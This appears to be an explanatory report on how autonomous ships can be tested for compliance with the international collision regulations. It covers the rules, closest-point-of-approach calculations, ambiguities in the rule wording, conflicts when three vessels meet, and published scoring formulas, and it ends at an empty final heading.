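# Verifying that autonomous vessels obey the international collision regulations

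## What do the collision regulations ask of a vessel?

The *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972* (COLREGs) contains the traffic rules of the sea. They determine which of two ships must turn away from the other, in which direction, and roughly how soon. The drafters wrote them for a human watchkeeper who looks out from the bridge, checks the radar and makes a judgement. On some vessels, software now chooses the course and speed without a person deciding each action. These autonomous vessels share the water with tankers, trawlers and yachts, so shipowners, navies and the government authorities that certify ships need evidence that the software obeys the same rules.

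States agreed the treaty in London on 20 October 1972, and it came into force on 15 July 1977, replacing rules from 1960. The treaty itself binds states, which undertake in Article I to give effect to the rules and impose them on ships through their own laws. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, administers the treaty. IMO's *COLREG* overview lists seven rounds of amendments between 1981 and 2013. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in both the IMO's safety committee and its Assembly, and it fails if more than a third of the parties object.

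Rule 1 covers all vessels on the high seas and on connected waters that seagoing ships can navigate, though local authorities may add special rules for harbours and rivers. Rule 3 defines a vessel as any watercraft used, or capable of being used, for transport on water, with no condition that anyone be aboard. Warships may carry special lights and signals, but Rule 1 gives them no such latitude in how they steer, and the American statute reproduced in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland* applies the rules to "all vessels, public and private". A navy's unmanned surface vessel and a crewless container ship therefore start from the same text, whatever else a state demands before it approves them. (For merchant ships the IMO has a separate instrument, the MASS Code, named after its term "maritime autonomous surface ship".)

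The regulations contain 41 rules in six parts, plus four annexes. Part B (Rules 4 to 19) governs steering, with separate sections for any visibility, for vessels in sight of one another and for restricted visibility. Parts C and D cover lights, shapes and sound signals. They also matter to steering, because a vessel's lights show others what kind of vessel she is and which way she is pointing. The wording is stable, and the steering rules in *Navigation Rules* (2026), which the American ocean agency NOAA issued in July, match the Coast Guard's text of 2024.

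### Duties in any visibility

The first paragraph of Rule 2 keeps the owner, master and crew answerable for neglecting the rules or any precaution that ordinary seamanship or the special circumstances of the case may require. The second requires them to allow for dangers and special circumstances that may make "a departure from these Rules necessary to avoid immediate danger". A master can therefore be at fault despite following the other rules to the letter, and can sometimes be right to break them.

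Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a look-out "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". Rule 6 requires a safe speed, at which the vessel can take effective action and stop within a distance suited to the conditions. The factors to weigh include visibility, traffic density, stopping distance, wind and current, and the depth of water. Vessels with radar must also consider, among other things, the chance that the radar will miss small craft and floating objects.

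Rule 7 covers how a vessel decides whether a risk of collision exists. The classic test uses the other ship's compass bearing, which is the direction in which she lies, measured in degrees clockwise from north. If she is getting closer and her bearing hardly changes, the two ships are heading for the same spot. A very large ship, a tow, or any vessel at close range may be dangerous even if her bearing is changing. Under Rule 7, "if there is any doubt such risk shall be deemed to exist." The rule also warns against assumptions based on scanty radar information.

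Rule 8 then describes good avoiding action. It should be positive, be taken "in ample time", and result in passing at a safe distance. A change of course or speed should be "large enough to be readily apparent to another vessel", and a series of small changes is bad practice. If necessary, the vessel must slow down or stop. Rule 8 gives no numbers for any of this, which makes tests hard to write. *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues, 2021) points out that a large turn is meant to show the other vessel's crew what a ship intends, even where a smaller turn would burn less fuel and still pass at a safe distance.

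### The closest point of approach

Navigators and software both put numbers on Rule 7 with two quantities. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance there will be between two vessels if neither changes course or speed, and the time to closest point of approach (TCPA) is how long they have until then. Some authors write DCPA for the distance. Call the vessel under test own ship and the other one the target ship. Let r be the target's position minus own ship's position, and v the target's velocity minus own ship's velocity, both as vectors. Then, in the standard form that Waltz and Okhrin (2022), in *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships*, also use:

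TCPA = −(r · v) / |v|²

CPA = |r + v × TCPA|

The dot product r · v is negative while the ships are closing, so TCPA is positive. TCPA becomes negative once they have passed each other.

In an example encounter, own ship steers north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour), and a target 4 nautical miles to the north-east, on a bearing of 045 degrees, steers west at the same speed. With east as the first coordinate and north as the second, r is (2.83, 2.83) miles. The target's velocity is (−12, 0) and own ship's is (0, 12), so v is (−12, −12) knots. The dot product is about −67.9 and |v|² is 288, which gives a TCPA of 0.236 hours, or about 14 minutes. Putting that into the second formula gives a CPA of zero, so both ships will reach the same point at the same moment, 2.83 miles north of where own ship started. After seven minutes, the range will have halved to 2 miles and the bearing will still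 be 045, which is the steady bearing of Rule 7.

A known weakness of the formula is that it assumes neither ship will turn. Waltz and Okhrin describe two ships running close together on almost the same course. Their closest approach may lie far in the future or well in the past, so the figures look harmless, yet a slight turn by either ship would immediately make the situation dangerous. They therefore include the current distance between the ships in their own measure of risk.

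### Which vessel gives way

When there is a risk of collision between two vessels in sight of one another, the rules classify the encounter by its geometry. In most cases, one is the give-way vessel, which must keep clear, and the other is the stand-on vessel, which must at first keep its course and speed.

Rule 13, on overtaking, overrides the other steering rules. A vessel is overtaking if she comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees abaft the beam (behind a line straight out to the other vessel's side). This angle matches the arcs of ships' lights, so at night a vessel in that sector would see the other's white sternlight but neither of her coloured sidelights. The overtaking vessel must keep clear, on whichever side she passes, until she is "finally past and clear". Drawing level does not turn the encounter into a crossing or release her from this duty. If she is in doubt whether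 she is overtaking, she must assume that she is.

Rule 14 covers two power-driven vessels meeting on "reciprocal or nearly reciprocal courses". Reciprocal courses differ by 180 degrees, as the English appeal judgment in *KIVELI & AFINA I* (2026) explains. Both vessels must turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side, so neither stands on. Here too, a vessel that is unsure whether she is meeting another head-on must act as if she were.

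Under Rule 15, any other encounter between two power-driven vessels is a crossing. The vessel with the other on her starboard side gives way and should avoid crossing ahead if circumstances allow. The UK Supreme Court has called the crossing rules "of cardinal importance to the safety of navigation".

In the worked encounter, the target is 45 degrees off own ship's starboard bow, and the two courses differ by 90 degrees. Own ship is 45 degrees off the target's port bow, well forward of the overtaking sector, so this is a crossing and own ship must give way. Rule 16 calls for "early and substantial action to keep well clear", which here would normally mean a turn to starboard to pass behind the target. Turning earlier and turning further both increase the CPA. If own ship turns 30 degrees immediately, the CPA rises from zero to 1.04 miles, ignoring the time a real ship takes to swing. If she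 turns only 10 degrees, it rises to 0.35 miles. If she waits seven minutes, until the range is 2 miles, and then turns 30 degrees, it rises to 0.52 miles.

Rule 18 sets an order of priority between different kinds of vessel. A power-driven vessel must keep out of the way of a sailing vessel, a vessel engaged in fishing, a vessel restricted in her ability to manoeuvre (such as a dredger or a cable layer) and a vessel not under command. A sailing vessel must keep clear of the last three, and a vessel engaged in fishing must keep clear of the last two so far as possible. A vessel is "not under command" when an exceptional circumstance, such as an engine failure, leaves her unable to manoeuvre, whether or not anyone is aboard. An autonomous vessel that is propelled by an engine and working normally is therefore a power-driven vessel under Rule 3, at the bottom of the order. Rule 13 overrides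 the order, so a yacht under sail that overtakes a cargo ship must keep clear of her. The rules for narrow channels and for traffic separation schemes, the marked lanes in busy straits, can also override it.

### The three stages of Rule 17

Rule 17 is the least intuitive of the steering rules because it requires a ship at risk of collision to keep its course and speed at first. The ship's duties change as the encounter goes on.

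In the first stage, the stand-on vessel must keep her course and speed so that the give-way vessel can predict where she will be and plan a manoeuvre around her. The second stage begins as soon as it becomes apparent to the stand-on vessel that the other is not taking appropriate action. She may then manoeuvre to avoid a collision, but does not have to. In the third stage, the two are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone, and the stand-on vessel must take "such action as will best aid to avoid collision". The give-way vessel remains under her duty to keep out of the way throughout.

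In the worked encounter, this means the target holds west at 12 knots while own ship approaches on her port bow. If own ship does nothing, the target may act at some point within those 14 minutes, and later she must. Rule 17 does not set a time for either. When she must act depends on how quickly own ship could still turn or stop, so that moment comes sooner if own ship is a loaded tanker than if it is a launch. When the target uses her permission to act, she should avoid turning to port if circumstances allow, because if own ship then made a late turn to starboard, it would head east, straight towards a target that had just turned south.

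Some sources count more than three stages. Commentators quoted on the maritime law service i-law count up to five, starting with a period before the vessels are close enough for any duty to arise, when each may manoeuvre freely. Du and colleagues use four in an alarm system for stand-on ships. The system estimates the other ship's intention, assigns the conflict to one of nine severity classes and helps the crew see which duty currently applies.

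### When the vessels cannot see each other

Give-way and stand-on roles exist only between vessels in sight of one another, which under Rule 3 means that one can be observed visually from the other. In or near fog, heavy rain or similar conditions, vessels out of each other's sight fall under Rule 19, and neither is the stand-on vessel. A ship that detects another by radar alone must work out whether a close-quarters situation is developing and, if so, take avoiding action in ample time. So far as possible, she should not turn to port for a vessel forward of her beam, unless she is overtaking it, or turn towards a vessel abeam or further back. A ship that hears a fog signal apparently ahead must slow to the minimum speed at which she can still steer, unless she has established that there is no risk of collision.

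If the worked encounter took place in fog, the target would no longer have a duty to keep its course and speed. Both ships would have to act, and because each is forward of the other's beam, neither should turn to port. A program that correctly identified the crossing but still treated the target as a stand-on vessel would be applying the wrong section of the rules.

### The system under test

An autonomous vessel has to turn raw sensor data into a rudder angle. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a repeating loop in which sensors detect other vessels, and software tracks them, predicts their movement, assesses the encounter, chooses a manoeuvre and carries it out. No single sensor is enough. Cameras lose range in haze and darkness, and radar picks up echoes from waves. The automatic identification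 system (AIS), by which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed, does not show vessels that have switched it off.

In *Towards A COLREGs Compliant Autonomous Surface Vessel in a Constrained Channel*, Meyers, McCord and colleagues (2022) ran such a chain on a small craft over a 3.4-mile mission on the Charles River in Boston. Its radar completed a sweep every 2.5 seconds. Software laid the echoes over a chart and discarded those that touched land. A Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines a prediction with each new measurement, then estimated the position and velocity of each remaining target. The program compared the target's heading with the craft's own to classify the encounter, drew a forbidden zone around the target based on the rule that applied, and planned new waypoints around the zone. Errors early in the chain affect every later step. If the tracker gets a target's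 heading wrong, the program may misclassify the encounter and follow the wrong rule, even if the planner works correctly.

A planner chooses the vessel's manoeuvre, and there are a few kinds. Rule-based planners follow explicit instructions such as "if crossing from starboard, turn right". People can read the reasoning, but Liu and colleagues note that such instructions are difficult to write for several vessels at once or for incomplete observations.

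Optimising planners search for the best manoeuvre within constraints. The planner in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) acts only when both CPA and TCPA fall below set thresholds. It works out which own-ship velocities would lead to a collision, adds a constraint for the side on which the rules require the ship to pass, and picks the permitted velocity closest to the preferred one. If no velocity qualifies, the ship stops. Choosing the closest permitted velocity is in some tension with Rule 8, because it tends to produce the smallest change that satisfies the constraints, and the rule calls for a change that other ships can easily see.

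Learned planners acquire their behaviour by trial and error in simulation. Waltz and Okhrin trained a neural network to steer a simulated 320-metre tanker, with rewards that depended partly on the rules. Larsen and colleagues did something similar with a model supply ship, and the planner in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) uses give-way rules written as a logical formula. Such systems can handle complicated traffic, but their behaviour depends on the situations they met in training, and nobody can tell from the network why it chose a turn. All three projects concentrate on giving way and largely omit the stages of Rule 17. Many real designs combine more than one family of planner.

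### Two distinctions that testing depends on

Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation checks that it is safe and effective in real operation. The Charles River craft shows why passing verification does not guarantee passing validation. Meyers and colleagues write that the COLREGs require a vessel to overtake on the right-hand side of the other, and they programmed the craft to do so, but Rule 13 contains no such requirement. A craft that always overtook on the right would pass a verification test because it met its specification, and the test would not expose the misreading of the rule. Passing on the right is usually harmless, but it could matter on a river with more room on the left.

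A vessel can also avoid a collision and still break the rules. Suppose own ship in the earlier example, heading north with the target on her starboard bow, turns 30 degrees to port instead of to starboard. The CPA is still 1.04 miles, but she now crosses about 1.2 miles ahead of the target, which Rule 15 requires her to avoid if she can. A test that measured only the miss distance would give both manoeuvres the same mark. The target could also make the encounter safe by turning away in the first minute, but this would break Rule 17.

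A breach can also be unavoidable when more than two ships meet, because the COLREGs assign duties in pairs. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) simulates three vessels converging in a triangle, so that each must give way to one neighbour and stand on for the other. Based on Rules 2 and 17, its planner ranks avoiding a collision above the encounter rules, and it measures collision, giving way and standing on separately. All three vessels turn to starboard and avoid a collision, but they all break their stand-on duty because every available path that honoured it would have made them worse at giving way.

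## Which parts of the rules are hard to turn into a test?

A test needs a clear line between passing and failing, and the steering rules contain few such lines. The 22.5 degrees that define overtaking are almost the only figure in them that a tester can use directly. The COLREGs give many more numbers for equipment and signals. For example, a ship of 50 metres or more must carry a masthead light visible at 6 miles, a prolonged blast lasts four to six seconds, and a ship moving through fog must sound one at least every two minutes.

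### Phrases without a number

Rule 8 uses the terms "ample time", "readily apparent" and "safe distance", and the rules also call for "early and substantial" action and a "safe speed". In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS*, Porathe (2019) examined such phrases from a programmer's point of view and found no figures in miles, minutes or degrees for any of them. A later survey, *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), still lists "safe distance" among the terms that lack a standard definition.

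Mariners do have rules of thumb, such as a guideline Porathe cites from the Nautical Institute, a professional body, to aim for a CPA of 2 miles in the open sea and 1 mile in restricted waters. In the worked encounter, where own ship steers north and the target approaches from 4 miles off the starboard bow, an immediate turn of 30 degrees gave a CPA of 1.04 miles. That meets the guideline for restricted waters but is almost a mile short of the one for the open sea, where own ship would have to turn 60 degrees at once to reach 2 miles.

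The right figure also depends on the traffic. Two ships alone on the ocean can pass far apart, but in the Straits of Malacca and Singapore a large turn away from one ship may lead to a close-quarters situation with another. A ship can also act too early. Porathe points out that software tracking every ship at long range might foresee a conflict hours before a human navigator would, and then make a turn that the navigators of nearby ships couldn't explain.

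The natural reading of "safe speed" is that a ship should be able to stop within the distance its crew can see. Porathe notes that ships in many parts of the world regularly sail when the crew cannot see their own bow from the bridge. A test based on that reading would fail routine conduct.

Numbers could come from practice. Porathe suggests studying AIS records for a particular area to learn how close navigators let other ships come and when they usually act. But local practice may depart from the rules. An officer on a fast ferry between Gothenburg and Frederikshavn told Porathe that the ferry kept out of the way of everything that moved, because she was so quick and manoeuvrable. A machine that learned its threshold from the ferry's tracks would give way when Rule 17 requires it to stand on.

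### One phrase, three sectors

Rule 14 applies when a vessel sees another "ahead or nearly ahead". Anyone who programs or tests a collision-avoidance system has to decide how wide "nearly" is, and researchers have chosen different widths. *Assessing Scene Generation Techniques for Testing COLREGS-Compliance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (Frey, Kargén and Varró, 2025) uses a sector of 5 degrees either side of the bow. *Staying on Spec* (2026), which covers monitoring a vessel's compliance as it sails, uses 10 degrees either side. *Resolving Legal Ambiguities for Safe MASS Navigation* (Verma, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) divides the horizon into 32 equal sectors and counts only one as ahead.

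Suppose own ship steers north at 12 knots, and a target 4 miles away, 7 degrees off the port bow, steers 166 degrees at the same speed. The bearing is steady, and the ships will collide in about ten minutes.

| Study | What counts as "ahead" | How it classifies this encounter | Own ship's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and colleagues | 5° either side of the bow | Crossing from port | Keep course and speed |
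| Verma and colleagues | One sector of 11.25° | Crossing from port | Keep course and speed |
| *Staying on Spec* | 10° either side of the bow | Head-on | Turn to starboard |

If the target turns 30 degrees to starboard straight away while own ship holds her course, they pass port side to port side, 1.04 miles apart. Own ship has behaved correctly as the stand-on vessel under the first two definitions, but she has failed under the third because she never turned to starboard. If she had turned, she would have passed under the third definition and failed under the first two.

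Rule 14 does not specify the angle at which an encounter stops being head-on. By night, it treats an encounter as head-on when a vessel sees the other's masthead lights "in a line or nearly in a line", or both her sidelights. At 7 degrees off the bow, only one sidelight should be visible, and the rule does not define "nearly". It also requires a vessel in doubt to assume that the encounter is head-on, which would favour the wider sector. But a program with a sharp boundary at 5 degrees will not treat an encounter at 7 degrees as doubtful unless its designer has also specified a margin of uncertainty, and the rule gives no figure for that margin.

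Time limits have the same effect. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* replaces the give-way vessel's duty with two deadlines. The vessel must complete its manoeuvre within a fixed time, and the risk of collision must be gone within twice that time. The choice of limit can change the result. In *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025), which describes software for steering simulated traffic, a simulated tanker complied with the rules on 85% of its trajectories, and most of its failures were in crossings where it had to give way. The figure rose to 92% when the researchers allowed 15 more seconds for the manoeuvre, though Rule 16 gives no reason to prefer either limit.

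A designer must also decide when a duty takes effect. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) requires a give-way encounter to persist for a set "reaction time" first, to represent the time a human operator would need to decide that the encounter is real and not a brief alignment of two courses. The allowance is sensible, but it adds another figure that the treaty does not contain, and whether a vessel reacted late may depend on the figure chosen.

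### Duties that rest on custom

The rules' references to seamanship are hard to turn into a test. Rule 2 holds ships to "the ordinary practice of seamen", and Rule 8 refers to "good seamanship". Margat and Stadermann, in *The Application of COLREGs by Autonomous and Unmanned Vessels*, treat the two phrases as synonyms and report that no universally accepted definition exists. One legal definition they cite sets the standard at the average good master and crew. A court can apply that standard with the help of expert witnesses, but a computer cannot measure it. In a survey they describe, seafarers put safety on board first, but their answers varied with age, rank and type of ship, and those more used to modern equipment attached less importance to seamanship.

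Researchers who build planners have tried to define seamanship. One group mentioned by Margat and Stadermann reduced it to lowering the risk of collision and taking early, appropriate action. Rule 8 already requires both, so the definition leaves out the unwritten part of seamanship. The classification societies, which set technical rules for ships and often inspect them on behalf of governments, have mostly avoided the problem. The few guidelines that mention seamanship, including those of Bureau Veritas and the American Bureau of Shipping, apply it to the remote operator, not the software. They are little help with a vessel whose software makes the decisions and calls on an operator only in an emergency.

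Departures under Rule 2 are harder still to test, because the tester has to judge what would have happened if the vessel had followed the other rules. Suppose an autonomous vessel turns to port in a crossing and nobody is hurt. The turn was lawful only if it was "necessary to avoid immediate danger". The tester can use a simulator to replay the encounter from the moment of the turn, with the vessel making the manoeuvre that the other rules prescribe, and see whether the ships collide. But the result depends on what the tester assumes the other ship would have done.

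Careful readers can disagree about what a rule requires even when its text looks firm. Verma and colleagues conclude that Rule 18 makes a ship constrained by her draught (too deep to leave the channel safely) the stand-on vessel when she meets a ferry crossing from starboard. But Rule 18 only requires other vessels to "avoid impeding" such a ship, and under Rule 8 she "remains fully obliged to comply" with the steering rules once there is a risk of collision. On that reading, the ferry should not have got in the way, but the deep ship must still give way to the ferry. A vessel programmed with one interpretation would fail a test based on the other.

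### Rules written for eyes and ears

Rule 5 requires a look-out "by sight and hearing". Margat and Stadermann find that legal authors generally agree cameras and microphones can do this job, but disagree on whether the wording must change first. The practical question is how good the sensors have to be. The classification society DNV requires an all-round view, and its guidelines call for a system that can recognise the lights, shapes and sound signals in the COLREGs. Bureau Veritas expects sensors to detect a life raft or a person in the water at several hundred metres. Such requirements are easier to test than "a proper look-out", but they cover only the objects they list.

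Lights are difficult for a machine to interpret because their meaning depends on colour, arrangement and rhythm. When the ship rolls, a single lamp jumps about in the camera image and may look like several. Some buoys mark the preferred channel with two flashes followed by one, and software may treat the groups as separate lights if it doesn't track them for long enough. Margat and Stadermann recommend checking camera detections against charts and AIS. Sound signals also have to be monitored over time. A ship in fog may leave two minutes between blasts, so a minute of silence doesn't show that the water ahead is empty.

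A look-out kept from shore is limited by how much video the vessel can send. Margat and Stadermann estimate that all-round video good enough to pick out objects at 5 kilometres would take about 150 megabits per second, which they consider more than satellite or medium-range radio links can carry. DNV also thinks continuous video would be difficult for a whole voyage, but that it may work for part of one, such as docking.

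The phrase "in sight of one another" causes the most trouble, because the give-way and stand-on roles apply only to vessels that meet this condition. The word "visually" in its definition dates from before infrared cameras and laser scanners were options for a ship's look-out, and the rules mention neither. The distinction between seeing a ship and detecting her "by radar alone" dates from 1960, according to Porathe, and followed a series of accidents involving ships with radar, most famously the loss of the *Andrea Doria* in 1956.

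In a hazy version of the worked encounter, own ship's infrared camera picks up the target at 3 miles, but the target's crew can see nothing and have only a radar echo. If the infrared image counts as visual observation, the ships are in sight and own ship may expect the target to hold her course, but the target's crew, applying Rule 19, may turn at any moment. Measuring visibility on board is not enough, because own ship could be in clear air while the target is hidden in a fog bank. Porathe suggests comparing the radar picture with the daylight camera, since a ship that appears only on radar is probably out of sight. A tester would have to vary fog, sensors and lighting separately, and decide for each combination which rules the vessel should have followed.

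### When may a stand-on vessel act, and when must she?

The stand-on vessel may act "as soon as it becomes apparent" that the other vessel is not taking appropriate action. This moment is hard to pin down because appropriate action must be early and substantial, and Rule 16 leaves both terms vague. Identifying it also depends on reading the other crew's intentions. Porathe recounts a collision in the English Channel in which the pilot of a bulk carrier assumed a ferry was crossing ahead on its usual run to Dover. The pilot turned to starboard in small steps to give way, but the ferry was turning to port to follow the outside of the traffic lanes, and the two ships collided.

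The 1972 rules changed when the stand-on vessel may act but did not specify a time. The U.S. Coast Guard (1973) explained that the new rule would let the stand-on vessel act "somewhat earlier" than the old one had, and would require it to act to avoid collision at the last stage.

One could calculate the start of that last stage from the give-way vessel's speed, turning circle and stopping distance, but the stand-on vessel seldom knows those figures, and the tester has to assume them. If the autonomous vessel takes the target's place in the worked encounter and the ship on her port bow never turns, the range shrinks by about 0.28 miles a minute. The duty to act begins after 10.6 minutes if the tester assumes that the other ship needs a mile to get clear, and after 12.4 minutes if the tester assumes half a mile. A vessel that turns at 11.5 minutes is nearly a minute late on the first assumption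 but still within her discretion on the second.

Rule 34 requires a vessel to "immediately" sound at least five short blasts if it doubts whether another vessel in sight is doing enough to avoid collision. A tester can record this outward sign of doubt with a microphone, but must again define "doubt" before judging whether the blasts were late.

### Conflicting duties when three ships meet

The COLREGs assign duties between pairs of ships, so adding a third ship to the worked encounter can create conflicting duties. Own ship and the original target, now ship A, move as before and will meet in 14 minutes if neither acts. Ship B is 2.5 miles from own ship, 45 degrees off the port bow, and steers east at 12 knots. On present courses, it will meet own ship in just under nine minutes. A and B will pass more than a mile apart, so neither needs to avoid the other.

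Own ship must give way to A and stand on for B. If it turns 30 degrees to starboard now, it will clear A by 1.04 miles but break its duty to B. If it keeps its course and speed for nine minutes to let B pass behind it, A will be about 1.45 miles away, and the same turn will clear A by only 0.38 miles. Slowing down would also break its duty to B.

*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* applies its separate measures of giving way and standing on to each other vessel in turn, so an early turn would show up as a pass against A and a failure against B. This is more informative than one overall mark, though someone still has to decide whether the vessel passed. (How to combine such measures into a score is a separate problem.)

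Verma and colleagues resolve some of these conflicts by ranking the duties, based on the text of the rules and court judgments. Immediate danger comes first, followed by the special status of vessels under Rule 18, visibility, channels and traffic lanes, and finally the encounter rules. In one of their examples, own ship must give way to a tanker from starboard and a fishing vessel to port, with shallow water to starboard. The fishing vessel ranks higher, so own ship may not turn towards it, and the method has own ship slow down substantially while turning slightly to starboard. The ranking does not help with A and B, because both duties come from the crossing rules and have the same rank. The choice then depends on general judgement about safe distance and good seamanship.

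It is easy to construct scenes in which the rules require a vessel both to give way and to stand on. Frey and colleagues looked for such conflicts in computer-generated scenes where every other vessel was on a collision course with own ship. Their search-based method produced a conflict in 39% of scenes with three vessels, including own ship, and in 60% of scenes with four. These percentages are a poor guide to how often such conflicts happen at sea, because the method was designed to put own ship in danger from every side. The team also took 76 scenes with three or four vessels from real AIS records, and none contained such a conflict.

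They also found what they call a missing rule. Two ships can each have the other on the port side and still be on course to collide. Rule 15 makes a ship give way only when the other is on her starboard side, so neither has to. Such a collision is possible because a large, slow ship takes up enough water for a small, fast one to run into her, whereas two points moving in straight lines could not collide this way. Rule 14 covers the case if the courses are nearly reciprocal. Otherwise, the ships have only the general duties of Rules 2 and 8, so a test program cannot assign the give-way and stand-on roles.

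### The case for leaving the rules vague

Many mariners would regard much of this vagueness as a strength. Porathe argues that a fully quantified text would be very long and would still miss unforeseen situations. Ships, equipment and training also change, so a distance that suited the ships of 1972 could be wrong for today's. On this view, the treaty should stay general and the software should contain the precise figures, adapted to place and traffic. The Nautical Institute's two distances support this view, because a fixed 2 miles would be unworkable in a busy strait and a fixed 1 mile would be needlessly close in mid-ocean.

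Hannaford, Maes and Van Hassel (2022), in *Autonomous ships and the collision avoidance regulations*, showed licensed deck officers the existing rules beside proposed amendments and asked which would better preserve safety once crewless ships were at sea. The officers accepted minor changes to some terms and definitions but did not want the rules quantified. Those with more experience were slightly more open to change. The survey was exploratory and the officers had been trained on the present wording, so it is better evidence of what they would accept than of what would be safest.

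Precise rules might also be easier to abuse. Clement, Dubromel and colleagues (2024) warn in *Hybrid Navigation Acceptability and Safety* that malicious actors could divert vessels that follow the rules rigidly, because they know how the machines will respond. A published give-way distance would make that easier, because anyone with a fast boat could push a cargo ship off course by repeatedly coming within that distance.

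These arguments are stronger for the treaty than for the test. A court applies "ample time" to one collision, after the event, with evidence from both ships and advice from experienced mariners. An authority approving an autonomous vessel must judge thousands of simulated encounters before any accident has happened, and it cannot examine each one in that much detail. It needs thresholds, even if they vary with the waters and the traffic, and its decision will depend partly on who chose them.

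## How can one encounter be scored for compliance?

The simplest way to grade an encounter is pass or fail. Heiberg, Larsen and colleagues graded their learned planner this way, running it 100 times each in head-on encounters, crossings from starboard and crossings from port. It behaved correctly every time, though they warned that this did not guarantee the same in more complex traffic. A perfect pass record doesn't distinguish a wide, early turn from one that barely qualified, and it can't reveal whether the next version of the software is slightly worse. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to calculate a graded score from a recorded track.

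Much of this work goes back to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues there objected in *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (2018) that many papers claimed COLREGs compliance without defining it. One planner they discuss never turned to port in a head-on encounter, but did not favor turns large enough for the other ship to notice. Their program grades a vessel as an observer on shore with perfect sensors would, using only the position logs of the vessels involved. It covers power-driven vessels in sight of one another.

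### Deciding which rule applies

The program first classifies the encounter using two angles. The relative bearing is the target's direction measured from own ship's bow. The contact angle is own ship's direction measured from the target's bow, with negative values on the target's port side. In the worked example, where own ship steers north and the target approaches from 4 miles off the starboard bow, the relative bearing is 45 degrees and the contact angle is −45 degrees.

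The program then works through a list of conditions, starting with overtaking. For a head-on encounter, both angles must be within 13 degrees of dead ahead, the default tolerance in Woerner and colleagues' method. Own ship is the give-way vessel in a crossing if the relative bearing is between 0 and 112.5 degrees and the contact angle is between −112.5 and +10 degrees, as in the worked encounter. The earlier target 7 degrees off the port bow counts as head-on, so a vessel that held her course there would fail.

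Evaluators can change the tolerances. Everything afterwards depends on them, because the program applies different deductions to give-way, stand-on and head-on vessels.

### Late, small and wrong-way turns

A give-way vessel loses marks for acting late, in proportion to how much of the distance she let slip away first:

lateness deduction = D × (detection range − range at manoeuvre) / detection range

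D is the largest deduction the evaluator wants to make. The program multiplies the vessel's score by one minus the result.

She also loses marks if the other ship might not notice what she has done. For turns of less than 30 degrees, the default formula is:

course deduction = 50% × (30° − size of turn) / 30°

A similar formula for speed deducts 50% if the vessel does not slow and nothing if she slows by half or more. If either deduction is below an allowance of 30%, the program applies neither, so a vessel can make her action plain by turning or by slowing. Otherwise it applies both. A vessel that turns 10 degrees without slowing has deductions of 33% for course and 50% for speed, so she keeps 0.67 × 0.50, or one third, of her score.

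The allowance makes the score jump abruptly. At the published defaults, a vessel that turns exactly 12 degrees without slowing keeps 35% of the score, while one that turns 12.1 degrees keeps all of it. Such a low threshold is hard to reconcile with the paper's own account of the law, in which courts have treated 35 degrees as the smallest readily apparent turn and common practice often requires at least 30.

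The program detects a crossing ahead from the contact angle at the closest point of approach. In the worked encounter, 30-degree turns to starboard and to port bring the ships equally close. After the starboard turn, own ship is at −120 degrees when the ships are closest, behind the target's port beam. After the port turn, it is at +30 degrees, off the target's starboard bow. Woerner and colleagues suggest a penalty for any contact angle between −80 and +165 degrees, a range that includes the port turn.

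In a head-on encounter, holding course or turning to port counts as a failure. The vessels should also pass port side to port side, and one of the proposed formulas grades this from the contact angle α and the relative bearing β at the closest point:

passing score = [(sin α − 1)/2]² × [(sin β − 1)/2]²

An exact port-to-port pass, with both angles at −90 degrees, scores 1. A starboard-to-starboard pass scores 0.

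The stand-on vessel loses points for changing course or speed. A course change under 2 degrees carries no deduction. Above that, the deduction rises linearly to 50 points at 30 degrees, so a vessel that turned 16 degrees would lose 25. The score penalizes speeding up more than slowing down. A vessel that sped up from 12 to 15 knots would keep only 64% of its score, but it would lose just 12.5 points for slowing to 9 knots.

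Some movements by the stand-on vessel should not lower its score. Courts have held that keeping course and speed includes normal navigation, such as slowing to pick up a pilot, and Woerner and colleagues want the score to allow for this. They also excuse action to avoid an imminent collision, since courts have usually put 25% of the blame on stand-on vessels that failed to act. But they leave the evaluator to decide when a collision has become imminent, and Rule 17 presents the same difficulty.

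### Why safety has its own score

A vessel can turn the right way and still pass too close, so Woerner and colleagues report safety separately from compliance. The evaluator sets four distances: the preferred closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest acceptable CPA, a near miss and a collision. The safety score is 100% beyond the preferred CPA and zero at the collision distance. In the basic version, it falls linearly from each distance to the next.

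An evaluator can also score which way the ships were pointing, on the reasoning that a ship crossing another's bow is in more danger than one passing astern at the same range. One suggested factor is (1 − cos α)/(1 − cos 80°) for contact angles α up to 80 degrees, and 1 beyond that. The 30-degree turn to starboard scores 1 on this factor and the turn to port scores 0.16, although the miss distance is the same. Evaluators can multiply the distance and angle scores, so that a vessel needs to do well on both, or take a weighted sum, so that a good score on one can make up for a poor score on the other.

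The two scores are not fully independent. Rule 16 requires the give-way vessel to keep well clear, so the published routine for that rule includes the safety score and then deducts marks for lateness and small turns. A vessel that passes too close therefore loses marks twice.

### Where the numbers come from

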